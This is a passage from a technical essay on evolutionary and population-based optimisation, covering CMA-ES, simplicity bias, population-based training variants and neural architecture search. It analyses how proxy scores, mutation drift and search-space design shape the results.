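Here $c_\sigma$ and $d_\sigma$ control the speed of adjustment. If the total is long, successive moves have pointed the same way and the program could have covered the distance in fewer, longer steps, so $\sigma$ grows. It shrinks when the total is short, because the moves have been undoing one another.

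Hansen also uses "unbiased" in another sense, to describe how these settings change. If the scores were random numbers unrelated to the candidates, the settings should stay the same on average. Otherwise the step size might explode or collapse whenever selection was weak. In CMA-ES, $m$, $C$ and $\ln\sigma$ are unbiased in this sense, but $\sigma$ is not. For example, if a step size is equally likely to double or halve, its logarithm stays the same on average, but the step size itself grows by a quarter on average. A designer can't make both $\sigma$ and $\ln\sigma$ unbiased, and Hansen prefers $\ln\sigma$.

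The requirement concerns averages, so a single run under random scores will still wander. It also lets designers choose what the program learns from a given set of survivors. Suppose the score rises steadily in one direction, the variance along it is 1, and the program keeps the best third of a very large sample. CMA-ES measures the survivors' steps from the old centre. Their average square is 1.47, so learning from them lengthens future steps along the slope. Some related algorithms instead measure the survivors' spread around their own average, which gives 0.28, so they would shorten future steps along the slope. Hansen warns that these algorithms can halt too early.

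CMA-ES passes the objective-swap test for one generation, because it draws candidates from $m$, $\sigma$ and $C$ alone, but it fails over many generations. Suppose the program minimises $x_1^2 + 100x_2^2$, which forms a valley along $x_1$. Hansen reports strong evidence, but no rigorous proof, that the optimal $C$ is proportional to the inverse of the function's curvature, which makes steps ten times as long in $x_1$ as in $x_2$. If the program instead minimised $100x_1^2 + x_2^2$, the longer steps would be in $x_2$. The two learned operators would therefore draw candidates from different distributions even if they started from the same centre with the same $\sigma$.

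The new score in such a test must rank candidates differently from the old one. CMA-ES uses scores only to rank candidates, so replacing a positive score with its square root would leave the entire run unchanged, and the test would not detect the dependence.

CMA-ES learns from whichever steps score well, even if the score is a poor proxy. In the earlier example of evolved summaries, if length raises the score more reliably than any other setting, mutations in length will grow larger. In terms of Frank's law, past selection will have altered the metric. Selection can then move the population towards overlong summaries faster than it could with the original mutations, even though each mutation is still equally likely to lengthen or shorten a summary.

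### Even mutation, uneven phenotypes

An operator that learns nothing can still strongly favour some designs, because many genotypes may produce the same phenotype. In *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied the outputs produced by uniformly random inputs. One example was RNA, a chain built from four chemical letters that folds on itself. A chain of 55 letters has about $10^{33}$ possible sequences but only about $10^{13}$ possible folds, and fewer than 0.1% of the folds account for half of the sequences. Half of the inputs led to 2% of the outputs in a model of the daily biological clock, and to 3% in a model of plant growth.

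The favoured outputs were simple ones. Dingle and colleagues propose that the probability $P(x)$ of an output $x$ has an approximate ceiling:

$$P(x) \lesssim 2^{-a\tilde K(x) - b}$$

Here $\tilde K(x)$ is an estimate of the length of the shortest description of $x$, usually obtained by compressing $x$, and $a$ and $b$ are constants that depend on the map. In the RNA case $a$ was 0.32, so ten extra bits of complexity lower the upper bound by a factor of about nine. Some simple outputs are also rare, since the formula gives only an upper bound.

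*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* (Johnston, Dingle and colleagues, 2022) explains the effect with monkeys at typewriters. A monkey has to hit 1,000 correct keys to type "01" 500 times in a row. If a computer runs whatever the monkey types, 21 correct keys are enough, because a program that short can print the whole sequence. Similarly, a simple design needs fewer specific instructions in the genotype, and each bit it leaves free roughly doubles the number of genotypes that produce it.

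Johnston and colleagues tested this in a simulation of self-assembling shapes. A bit string specified up to 16 kinds of square tile and which edges stuck together. Mutation flipped every bit with the same probability. The score depended only on the number of tiles in the finished shape and was highest at 16. There are 13,079,255 possible shapes of that size, and only 17 of them belong to the two most symmetric classes. Those 17 made up about 30% of the shapes that took over the population, about 230,000 times their share of the possible shapes. Selection can explain why the shapes had 16 tiles but not why they were symmetric, because every 16-tile shape had the same score.

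This bias does not depend on the objective. If the tester rewarded shapes of 12 tiles, the bit flips and assembly rules would stay the same, so a given parent would produce the same distribution of shapes. Johnston and colleagues also ran whole simulations with randomly assigned scores, and the outcomes were still biased towards simple shapes in much the same way.

A bias toward regular designs helps if the designers want something regular and hinders if the best design is irregular. *Bias in the arrival of variation can dominate over natural selection* argues that such a bias can outweigh selection, using Richard Dawkins's "biomorphs", simple branching figures that a computer generates from a few genes. If one design scores slightly higher than another but arises a thousand times less often, the more common design may take over the population long before the better one appears.

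The evidence from living things is less clear than the simulation. For RNA chains of 30 letters, Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between how often a fold appears in a database of natural RNA and how often it appears among random sequences. For 100-letter chains, using a coarser classification of folds, the correlation was 0.92. Selection may have contributed to these correlations, because researchers can't give all natural folds equal fitness. Johnston and colleagues also expect the bias to be weak in traits that depend on many genes.

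Not every map favours simplicity. Dingle and colleagues expect this bias when a map's rules are simple and it has many outputs but far more inputs. They found that a map built from a 32-by-32 table of random numbers strongly favoured some outputs, but not the simple ones. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that researchers have yet to determine which systems show the bias. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists deep neural networks among those that do.

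Engineers sometimes adjust mutation rates by hand because changes to some parts of a program have larger effects than changes to others. Tiso, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Biological insights on grammar-structured mutations improve fitness and diversity*, evolved optimisers, the procedures that adjust a neural network's weights during training. Changing a numerical constant usually alters an optimiser slightly, whereas removing the gradient makes it useless. In earlier work with a uniform mutation rate of 0.15, most of the optimisers had failed to function. Tiso and colleagues kept that rate for constants, but lowered it to 0.05 for swaps between constants and other variables and to 0.01 for the parts that matter most. Both the best and the average optimisers improved. No part mutated more than before, so the comparison doesn't show whether the improvement came from uneven rates or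 from less mutation overall.

These rates pass the objective-swap test even over many generations because the program never changes them. But they reflect what Tiso and colleagues knew about training neural networks, and engineers with a different goal would have chosen different rates.

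## Population-based training

Engineers who train a neural network have to choose its training settings, or hyperparameters. One of these is the learning rate, which determines how far each step of gradient descent moves the weights. A poor choice can ruin a run, and the best value often changes as the network learns. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed evolving the settings while training is under way. Their algorithm trains a population of networks side by side, usually a few dozen, and each network goes through the same cycle:

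1. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights for a set number of steps.
2. The program evaluates the network, which gives its selected score.
3. If the score is in the bottom 20% of the population, the network takes over the weights and settings of another, which the program picks at random from the top 20%.
4. The program multiplies each copied setting by either 1.2 or 0.8, at random.
5. Training resumes.

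A network outside the bottom 20% skips steps 3 and 4. On 15 levels of DeepMind Lab, a set of 3D game environments, the best agents averaged 106% of human performance, against 93% for the same number of networks with fixed, randomly chosen settings. In English-to-German translation, the method achieved a test score of 22.65, against 22.30 for an extensively hand-tuned schedule.

### Inherited weights and perturbed settings

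The algorithm varies settings by blind perturbation and weights by gradient descent on a training loss. Copies inherit whatever their parent has learned, so inheritance is Lamarckian.

In the translation experiment, selection used BLEU rather than the training loss. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, and gradient descent usually can't optimise it directly. Suppose a tester replaced BLEU with a score for short sentences but kept the networks, their settings and the training loss the same. Gradient descent would take the same steps, and a copied learning rate would still be equally likely to rise or fall. Only the choice of networks to copy would change, so both kinds of variation are objective-independent.

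Gradient descent is correlated with benefit because engineers choose a loss whose reduction tends to improve translations. The networks would therefore get better without any selection. In the Price equation, this improvement appears as a large transmission term that doesn't depend on the selected score.

The game-playing agents are a less clear case because training and selection both used the game's reward. If the tester changes only the ranking score, the weight updates stay the same, but changing the game's reward also changes the gradient, so the variation in weights then depends on what the search selects for.

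Selection can still move a candidate in a direction that its own training does not. Jaderberg and colleagues give a toy example in which the score is $1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$ and two candidates start at $(0.9, 0.9)$. Training moves only $\theta_0$ towards zero in one candidate and only $\theta_1$ in the other, so each reaches a score of about 0.4 on its own. When the weaker candidate copies the stronger every four steps and slightly perturbs its direction of training, the pair reaches the maximum of 1.2. Most of the improvement comes from the copying.

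### The drift hidden in 1.2 and 0.8

The two factors average 1, so the perturbation is zero-mean on the ordinary scale. But perturbations multiply, and one increase followed by one decrease leaves a setting at $1.2 \times 0.8 = 0.96$ of its original value. The geometric mean of the factors, which is the typical effect of one perturbation, is $\sqrt{0.96} \approx 0.98$. Without selection, a typical setting therefore falls to

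$$0.96^{10} \approx 0.66 \quad\text{after 20 perturbations, and}\quad 0.96^{25} \approx 0.36 \quad\text{after 50.}$$

The expected average does not fall, because a few settings that happen to rise many times become very large. After 50 perturbations, about three-quarters of settings are below their starting value. Hansen's rule for CMA-ES, which keeps the logarithm of the step size unbiased, prevents this kind of drift.

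Jaderberg and colleagues report that their method discovered learning-rate decay by itself, but drift could have produced some of that decay. In the translation runs, the learning rate ended with a roughly exponential decline, as it would under a steady loss of 2% per perturbation. Each run had up to 200 rounds. In each round, a network was compared with one random rival and replaced by a copy of it only if the rival was significantly better, so on average at most half of the networks changed settings. That allows roughly 100 perturbations per line of descent, enough to reduce a typical learning rate to 13% of its initial value. The true number of perturbations was probably much lower. Drift also can't explain why the learning rate first rose by three orders of magnitude, or why another setting, the number of steps over which an agent learns to use its memory, gradually increased on one DeepMind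 Lab level.

Other experiments show that learning rates can fall without this drift. Jaderberg and colleagues used balanced factors of 2.0 and 0.5 when training image generators. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) and *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025), two later papers on the method's weaknesses, also used balanced factors.

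| Experiments | Factors | Average | Geometric mean | Learning rate under population-based training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaderberg and colleagues, games and translation | 0.8, 1.2 | 1 | 0.98 | Fell in several runs |
| Jaderberg and colleagues, image generators | 0.5, 2.0 | 1.25 | 1 | Fell |
| Dalibard and Jaderberg, image classifier | 0.5, 0.8, 1.25, 2.0 | 1.14 | 1 | Fell from the start |
| Doulazmi and colleagues, simulated robots | 0.8, 1.25 | 1.03 | 1 | Fell too far in a run shown as an example |

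In the last three rows, the perturbation doesn't tend downward on either scale, so selection probably caused the decline. In the first row, drift and selection act in the same direction, and the published results don't separate their effects.

A control run with shuffled scores would show how far the logarithm of the learning rate falls through perturbation alone, and any further decline in an ordinary run would come from selection. The comparisons in the 2017 analysis varied the population size, the replacement rule, what networks copied and whether settings could change during training, but none randomised the scores.

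Borghi, Im and Pareschi (2026), in *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics*, analyse a version in which the perturbation adds a random number with a mean of zero. For a very large population, they prove that the average setting $\bar h$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\bar h}{dt} = \bar h_{\text{copied}} - \bar h$$

where $\bar h_{\text{copied}}$ is the average setting of the networks chosen for copying, before perturbation. The right side is the selection term of the Price equation, and the perturbation contributes nothing. The same would hold for the logarithm of a setting under balanced factors. With 1.2 and 0.8, each perturbation would subtract a further 0.02 from the logarithm.

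### PB2: choosing settings from past scores

Random perturbation needs a large population to find good settings. PB2, or Population Based Bandits, keeps the copying step but chooses the new settings with a statistical model. Parker-Holder, Desai and colleagues (2021), in *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL*, describe how it works. After every round, the program records each network's settings and how much its score rose during that round. It fits a Gaussian process to these records, a model that gives both a predicted gain $\mu(x)$ for any settings $x$ and the uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ of that prediction. It then chooses the settings that maximise

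$$\mu(x) + \sqrt{\beta}\,\sigma(x)$$

The constant $\beta$ determines how much the program favours settings whose results are uncertain. Because the best settings change during training, the program gives older records less weight. When several networks need new settings at once, the program lowers its estimate of the uncertainty around each choice before making the next, so that the networks don't all get the same settings.

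PB2 fails the objective-swap test. Suppose that in the last round a learning rate of 0.001 raised one score by 2 points and a rate of 0.0001 raised it by 1 point, while the gains were reversed for a second score. If the model's uncertainty is the same for both rates, PB2 selects 0.001 under the first score and 0.0001 under the second for the same parent. The original algorithm would multiply the parent's rate by 1.2 or 0.8 under either score. The tester has to recompute the recorded gains with the new score and refit the model to detect the difference.

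In the first version of PB2, this dependence applied only to numerical settings. The method still chose at random among categories, such as different ways of altering the training images. Parker-Holder and colleagues later extended the learning from past results to those choices.

### Short-term gain as a proxy

Choosing the largest gain in every round does not always maximise the final score, although Parker-Holder and colleagues treat the two as equivalent. The gains add up to the final score, but each choice also affects which gains are possible later. Suppose a high learning rate adds 1 point now and prepares the network to gain 5 when the rate drops, whereas a low rate adds 3 points now and 1 later. A greedy schedule, which takes the larger immediate gain, totals 4 instead of 6. Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman (2025), in *To be greedy, or not to be*, find that the theoretical guarantees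 for PB2 and similar methods apply to the greedy schedule, although earlier work had claimed that they applied to the best one.

The original algorithm has the same problem because it selects on current performance, which is only a proxy for performance at the end of training. Lowering the learning rate usually improves performance immediately, as the network settles into the best solution nearby, but keeping it high for longer lets the network find a better one. Networks whose rates happened to fall therefore win the early comparisons, and their copies replace networks that would have done better later.

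Dalibard and Jaderberg compared population-based training with a standard hand-tuned learning-rate schedule on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training images. The hand-tuned schedule holds the learning rate high for much of training and then divides it by ten three times. Population-based training, with 50 networks and a selection round every 2,400 steps, lowered the rate from the start. To judge the schedules apart from the weights that had evolved with them, they trained new networks from scratch on each schedule. Test accuracy averaged 71.7% with the evolved schedules and 76.6% with the hand-tuned one. The perturbations had no downward tendency, so selection alone, acting on a proxy, led the population to the worse schedules.

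Their remedy, FIRE PBT, divides the population into groups. The first group competes on current accuracy as before. For each network in the other groups, a separate worker copies the weights, trains them with the best settings from the next group down, and scores the network by how fast accuracy improves. A network with a high learning rate can then score well if it improves quickly once that rate falls. Schedules found this way reached 76.5% accuracy, about the same as the hand-tuned one. The rate of improvement is also a proxy, because using it assumes that, of two equally accurate networks training with similar settings, the one improving faster will end up better.

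Doulazmi and colleagues object that "the best proxy for long-term performance is long-term performance itself". Their method, MF-PBT, divides 32 networks into four groups that undergo selection every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million training steps. A weak network in a frequently selected group can take both weights and settings from a less frequently selected one. In the other direction only weights pass, which protects the slower groups from learning rates that fell too early. The table compares MF-PBT with ordinary population-based training (PBT), selected every million steps, and with random search, in which settings never change. The numbers are rewards on simulated robot tasks, averaged over the middle half of seven runs:

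| Task | Random search, 50 million steps | PBT, 50 million | Random search, 1 billion | PBT, 1 billion | MF-PBT, 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 9,021 | 8,348 | 17,713 | 16,171 | 23,793 |
| Hopper | 2,437 | 2,542 | 2,498 | 2,519 | 2,819 |
| Ant | 6,858 | 6,820 | 9,050 | 7,900 | 9,654 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,906 | 4,914 | 5,503 | 5,143 | 5,837 |
| Walker2D | 3,309 | 3,822 | 7,005 | 3,870 | 9,545 |

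Early on, ordinary population-based training matched or beat random search on most tasks. After a billion steps, it was behind on four of the five and had hardly improved on Walker2D. PB2 also fell behind random search in the long run, despite its better proposals.

Population-based training still fell behind independent networks on some tasks when Doulazmi and colleagues fixed every setting and let the program copy only weights, so changes in settings were not the only cause. They attribute this to a loss of diversity, as copies of the early leaders fill the population. Family trees from two experiments by Jaderberg and colleagues show that this can go so far that every final network descends from a single initial one.

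Less frequent selection reduces the problem but lets poor networks waste computing time for longer, and the best interval varies by task. Borghi and colleagues' theory helps explain why the interval matters. They prove that the average setting moves towards the best one if selection is strong enough and there is a single best setting, but they assume that weights settle under their current settings between rounds. Frequent selection can favour a network whose learning rate has just dropped, because it may briefly outperform one that would later overtake it.

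### Copying and perturbation in language models

Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, apply the method to language models that learn from automatically checked answers. They train eight copies of a model and compare them after equal computing time, so that a copy doesn't win merely because it trained longer. A copy in the bottom quarter receives another copy's weights only if it is far behind the leader. If it is moderately behind, it keeps its weights and the program perturbs its settings. To perturb a numerical setting, the program multiplies or divides it, with equal probability, by a random factor that is usually between 1.1 and 1.5.

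This perturbation has no preferred direction on a logarithmic scale, but it still depends partly on the objective. Under a different score, the same model might rank higher and keep its settings. The score affects whether a model's settings change but not the direction of the change, much as stress can raise an organism's mutation rate.

Xu and colleagues separated the effects of copying and perturbation on a set of logic puzzles. These are average test accuracies over the last fifth of training:

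| Method | Well-tuned initial settings | Poor initial settings |
|---|---|---|
| Independent models | 75.4% | 40.9% |
| Copying without perturbation | 77.7% | 70.1% |
| Copying and perturbation | 77.6% | 76.4% |

With poor initial settings, copying alone accounted for 29 of the 36 points gained, because it replaced models whose training had collapsed. Perturbation added the other six or so. With well-tuned settings, perturbation added nothing to the average.

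Xu and colleagues also perturbed the initial settings of five of the eight models, then trained all eight independently on a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and other tasks. Average accuracy was 45.9%, compared with 49.3% for models that all kept the hand-tuned settings. Yet the model with the highest validation score reached 60.0% on the test, compared with 56.8% for the model with the highest validation score in the unperturbed group. This fits the usual pattern for blind variation, in which most changes do harm. The full method averaged 60.6%, and 59.8% when repeated with a different random seed.

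In the puzzle run with well-tuned settings, the learning rate rose early and later fell. The balanced perturbation can't explain a consistent rise or fall, but chance can move a setting a long way in a population of eight. Repeated runs would show whether the same schedule recurs.

The full method stayed ahead of the independently trained models for all 66 hours of training. That doesn't rule out the long-term problem, since in the robot tasks ordinary population-based training also compared well with random search at 50 million steps and fell behind only later.

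## Neural architecture search

In neural architecture search, designers fix a search space, the set of network layouts (architectures) that the program may consider. The program then looks for the layout that is most accurate after training. Unlike population-based training, which changes settings while a network learns, architecture search usually has to train every candidate from scratch to score it.

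In *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018) used evolution to design image classifiers. Each classifier is a stack of small modules called cells. One kind of cell keeps the image's resolution and the other reduces it. A cell contains five combinations, each of which applies one operation to each of two earlier results and adds the outputs. Across the two kinds of cell, an architecture therefore consists of 20 operations and their 20 inputs.

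### Ageing evolution

The program draws 100 random architectures, trains each one briefly and scores it by its accuracy on images held back from training. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw $S$ members of the population at random.
2. Copy the most accurate of them and mutate the copy.
3. Train this child from scratch, score it and add it to the population.
4. Discard the oldest member, however accurate it is.

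The main experiments used $S = 25$ and stopped after 20,000 networks, which took 450 graphics processors about seven days. The program returns the most accurate network it has trained at any point.

One of the two main mutations replaces an operation with a random choice from a list of eight. The other keeps the operation but connects it to a different result in the cell, chosen at random from those that would not create a loop. Both are equally likely to change any of the 20 places. In 5% of rounds, the program copies the parent unchanged. None of these random choices uses the parent's accuracy, so the variation is objective-independent.

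The number $S$ sets the strength of selection. With $S = 25$, the best member of the population becomes the parent in about 22% of rounds. With $S = 1$, step 2 has only one candidate, so accuracy has no effect on which architectures reproduce. Real and colleagues describe this case as a type of random search. The population moves through the search space one change at a time, as in a neutral chain, and accuracy matters only in choosing the final winner. Unlike architectures drawn independently, each child still resembles its parent.

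With $S = 25$, selection changed a trait that the evaluator never measured, the number of connections into a cell's output. In the final populations, this number averaged three standard deviations above its value in random architectures. Real and colleagues then trained networks with different numbers of these connections and confirmed that having more improved accuracy. A run without selection ($S = 1$) would have been a stricter comparison, because repeated mutation alone might also shift the number of connections.

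Selection may also have unintentionally favoured fast networks. Many machines trained networks in parallel, and fast networks finished sooner, so they could become parents earlier. Real and colleagues suggest that this is why the evolved networks needed less computation than equally accurate ones from another search method, but they didn't test the idea.

### Why the program discards the oldest

The usual rule discards the least accurate member of the sample instead of the oldest member of the population. Because training is noisy, a mediocre architecture sometimes reaches a high accuracy by luck, and under this rule it can stay in the population for the whole experiment. If it remained the top scorer among 100 members, it would be the parent more than 4,000 times in 20,000 rounds.

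Under ageing evolution, a design that scores well by luck leaves the population after 100 rounds, with about 22 children. The children inherit its layout, but the program trains each of them from scratch, so the lucky score is not passed on. A layout lasts only if its descendants also score well, which limits the winner's curse, the tendency to select designs whose scores overstate their quality.

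Real and colleagues compared the two rules in small experiments on five combinations of dataset and search space. Ageing gave significantly higher accuracy in four of them. The exception used a dataset so large that the runs had to be very short. In the two larger search spaces, every run with ageing beat every run without it. Ageing also did better in a few full-size runs.

They also evolved bit strings to isolate the effect of noise. Each string's score was its fraction of zeros plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, matching the noise they had observed in network training. The two rules did about equally well on short strings, but ageing did better on longer ones.

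These results show that ageing helps, but not how much of the benefit comes from retraining. Ageing also keeps the population more varied, because no early leader can produce children indefinitely. An experiment that kept the usual rule but regularly retrained long-lived members would separate the two effects. Ageing doesn't protect the final choice, since the program still returns the top scorer of all 20,000 networks. Real and colleagues therefore took the best 20 networks from each run, retrained larger versions and measured their accuracy on separate test images.

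### Uniform draws from a chosen list

A uniform draw gives every item on a list the same chance of being picked, but the designers choose the list. Of the eight operations in the main experiments, five are convolutions, which slide a small filter across the image. Two are pooling operations, which summarise small patches, and one passes its input on unchanged. A uniform draw therefore has a five in eight chance of picking a convolution. If the designers had listed only one type of convolution, the chance would be one in four.

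They also chose to repeat cells and set the number of cells in a network. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) suggests that this search space became popular because its restrictions favour architectures that perform well.

Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, measured how much such choices matter by giving the designer's role to a language model. For each task, the model designed a starting network, or seed, and wrote alternatives for its parts. A conventional algorithm then searched the combinations. Jeong and colleagues compared random search in these spaces with published results for random search in einspace, a much broader space built from basic operations. The table gives test errors on three classification tasks:

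| Task | Broad space, 1,000 random architectures | Designed space, 160 random architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 12.99% | 0.46% |
| CIFARTile | 69.10% | 11.28% |
| Chesseract | 38.54% | 33.51% |

The designed spaces gave better results with less than a sixth of the evaluations. Some of the improvement came from better training settings. When Jeong and colleagues retrained an evolved CIFARTile network with einspace's settings, its error rose from 8.48% to 17.99%, still far below 69.10%.

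The seed mattered as well. On CIFARTile, the standard network ResNet-18 had an error of 52.87%, and evolving it for 160 evaluations reduced this to 21.99%. The language model's seed, which also took 160 evaluations to find, had an error of 11.20% before evolution began. The language model's seed beat evolution from a standard network on four of the five tasks that allowed this comparison.

An architecture search can select only from the options in its search space. On a task from fluid dynamics, one language model wrote alternatives for the most important layers, but all the alternatives kept the same central operation, and evolution failed to improve the seed. Another model included a different operation. Evolution selected it, and the result improved.

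### Comparisons with random search

*Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) recommends two baselines. Random sampling draws one architecture, so its average result measures the quality of the search space. Random search draws many and keeps the best, so it adds a single round of selection. Any further gain from evolution comes from selecting repeatedly and building on the architectures selected earlier.

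A single round of selection can find an architecture near the top of the space. According to *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, the best of $k$ random architectures lies on average in the top $100/k$ per cent, or the top 0.5% for 200 draws. How much better such an architecture performs depends on the space. The popular DARTS space contains about $10^{18}$ architectures, but their accuracies differ little. In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained networks that different methods had picked from 100,000 DARTS architectures. A random pick had a test error of 3.09%, while the best of three selection methods achieved 2.81%, which is less than a tenth lower.

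Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun (2026), in *ZAPS*, compared ageing evolution with random search on NAS-Bench-201, a table of 15,625 architectures with known accuracies. Each method could evaluate 200 architectures, and the results are averages over 200 runs. The accuracies below follow from the shortfalls that they report:

| Dataset | Highest accuracy in the space | Best found by random search | Best found by evolution | True top 100 found by random search | True top 100 found by evolution |
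|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.57% | 90.97% | 91.47% | 1.4% | 27.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 73.26% | 72.04% | 73.22% | 1.4% | 35.1% |

On CIFAR-10, evolution improved accuracy by only half a percentage point, so repeated selection contributed little to the quality of the final network. Most of that quality came from the search space and from one round of picking the best architecture. Selection still steered the search strongly, as evolution found about 19 times as many of the top 100 architectures, but the accuracy gap is narrow because many good architectures are almost equally good. Touayouch and colleagues did not count repeat visits to an architecture against evolution's budget, though these would have used 19% of it.

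Random search leaves more room for improvement in NAS-Bench-101, a larger space. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) reports that random search averaged 93.66% accuracy after training 2,000 networks, when the best possible result was 94.18%. Touayouch and colleagues compared evolution with random search on a sample of 9,781 architectures from this space. With 500 evaluations, evolution found 20.1% of the top 100 architectures and random search 5.0%. The comparison probably understates evolution's advantage, because about a third of its mutations led to architectures it had already tried, and the program replaced these with random draws.

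In the spaces that the language model designed, by contrast, evolution and random search each did better on three of six tasks, so repeated selection had no consistent advantage. That result doesn't extend to large and varied spaces, where random search does poorly, according to the 2023 survey.

### Scores without training

Training thousands of networks takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for substitutes. A zero-cost proxy is a score computed from an untrained network, usually in seconds. The proxy nwot measures how differently the network responds to different images. Synflow sets every input to one and adds up how much each connection contributes to the output. The simplest proxy is the number of parameters.

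Krishnakumar, White and colleagues computed 13 proxies on 28 combinations of search space and task in *NAS-Bench-Suite-Zero* (2022). No proxy did well on all of them. Counting parameters or arithmetic operations often worked as well as more elaborate scores.

Many of the proxies also correlated more strongly with network size than accuracy did. Across DARTS architectures, the correlation with parameter count was 0.95 for nwot, 0.62 for Synflow and 0.47 for accuracy. On NAS-Bench-101, the figures were 0.74, 0.57 and 0.09.

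Krishnakumar and colleagues tried to correct such tendencies by dividing the proxy $f(a)$ of an architecture $a$ by a measure $b(a)$ of what it favours:

$$f'(a) = \frac{f(a)}{b(a) + C}$$

A larger constant $C$ makes the correction weaker. Suppose $b$ counts the operations in a cell, and two cells have 2 and 6 operations. With $C = 0$, their scores are divided by 2 and 6, so the larger cell's score shrinks three times as much. With $C = 100$, the divisors are 102 and 106, so the ratio of the scores hardly changes.

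They chose $C$ in three ways: to remove the tendency, to match it to the tendency in the true accuracies, or to make the proxy as accurate as possible. The last four columns give the proxy's correlation with accuracy:

| Proxy and search space | What it favours | Original | Tendency removed | Tendency matched | Best $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of weights, NAS-Bench-201 (CIFAR-10) | Convolutions over pooling | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
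| nwot, DARTS | Convolutions over pooling | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.49 |
| Synflow, NAS-Bench-201 (CIFAR-100) | Larger cells | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Synflow, NAS-Bench-201 (ImageNet16-120) | Larger cells | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Operation count, DARTS | Fewer skip connections | 0.43 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.43 |

Krishnakumar and colleagues conclude that reducing bias can improve proxies, but the best correction helped in only two of the five cases, by at most 0.03. Finding that correction also required the true accuracies, which proxies are meant to make unnecessary. Removing the bias completely made every proxy worse, so much of these proxies' correlation with accuracy may come from the bias itself. However, division is a crude correction that could remove other information too.

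### Proxies against a parameter count

A review, *Zero-Shot Neural Architecture Search* (2023), found that the number of parameters predicted accuracy better than most proxies in several settings. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with newer proxies. They used four search spaces, including one in which networks differ only in the width of their layers. The table shows some of the rank correlations with accuracy, where 1 would be a perfect ranking:

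| Score | NAS-Bench-201 | NAS-Bench-101 | TransNAS-Bench-101 | Widths only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.724 | 0.397 | 0.510 | 0.824 |
| nwot | 0.759 | 0.309 | 0.469 | 0.488 |
| Synflow | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.555 | 0.891 |
| ZiCo | 0.790 | 0.621 | 0.568 | 0.841 |
| AZ-NAS, a combination of four scores | 0.897 | 0.676 | 0.608 | 0.756 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that no single proxy reliably beats the simple counts, though in their figures ZiCo is a partial exception. This proxy, introduced in *ZiCo* (2023), measures how stable the network's gradients are. It beat the parameter count in all four spaces, but by only 0.017 in the last.

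However, better ranking did not lead to better choices. Yang and colleagues used each score to pick the best of 3,000 architectures from NAS-Bench-201, five times for each of three datasets. On every dataset, the architectures picked using ZiCo had the same average accuracy as those picked using parameter count (93.71%, 70.73% and 42.80%), and the same variation between runs. Two other proxies, GradSign and SWAP, matched these figures too. All three proxies almost certainly selected the largest networks.

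Touayouch and colleagues found a larger failure at the top of the ranking. Of 13 proxies, nwot had the highest rank correlation with accuracy on CIFAR-10, 0.78, but its 200 highest-scoring architectures included none of the 100 most accurate. The best of them was less accurate than the best of 200 random architectures. Synflow had a lower correlation, but its top 200 included 22 of the 100 most accurate. A proxy can achieve a high correlation over the whole space largely by separating poor networks from decent ones, but selection acts on the highest scores.

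Yang and colleagues trained a small sample of architectures for a few epochs (passes through the training data) and used the results to correct a combined proxy. This took about 1% of the computation needed to train every candidate fully. The corrected ranking beat the parameter count in four spaces, with correlations from 0.715 to 0.946. In the DARTS space, the two were about equal, at 0.516 for the corrected ranking and 0.508 for the parameter count.

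### What a search on Zen-Score selects

Lin, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Zen-NAS*, describe an evolutionary search that selects on a proxy alone. Their Zen-Score measures how strongly an untrained network's output reacts to small changes in its input. The program fills the network with random weights, feeds it random noise, changes the noise slightly and records the average change in output, $\Delta$. Normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, would hide part of the effect, so the score adds their scaling factors $\bar\sigma_i$ back in:

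$$\text{Zen-Score} = \log\Delta + \sum_i \log\bar\sigma_i$$

Without normalisation, the size of the output grows exponentially with the number of layers. Its logarithm therefore rises roughly in proportion to depth, so deeper networks tend to score higher.

The search works as follows:

1. Pick any member of the population, with equal probability.
2. Pick one of its blocks at random and randomly change properties such as its width and depth, which can at most halve or double.
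3. Reject the child if it exceeds a limit on computing cost or on the number of layers.
4. Otherwise, compute its Zen-Score and add it to the population.
5. If the population is now too large, remove the member with the lowest Zen-Score.

Parents reproduce regardless of their scores, so selection acts only through removal. Mutation doesn't depend on the score either, but it may still favour larger networks. If the program draws the width factor uniformly between 0.5 and 2, two-thirds of the draws widen the layer, and the average factor is 1.25. Selection also favours larger networks, and only the limits in step 3 restrict growth. The population should therefore end up with networks about as large and deep as those limits allow.

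A related search shows why the limit on depth is necessary. *MAE-DET* (2021), which designs networks that detect objects in images, selects on a similar proxy, entropy. It caps the number of layers because entropy and accuracy rise together only up to a certain depth, beyond which networks have high entropy but perform worse. Length and usefulness diverged in the same way in the example of evolved summaries. *DeepMAD* (2023) likewise holds that maximising entropy is not enough, and adds a second measure, effectiveness.

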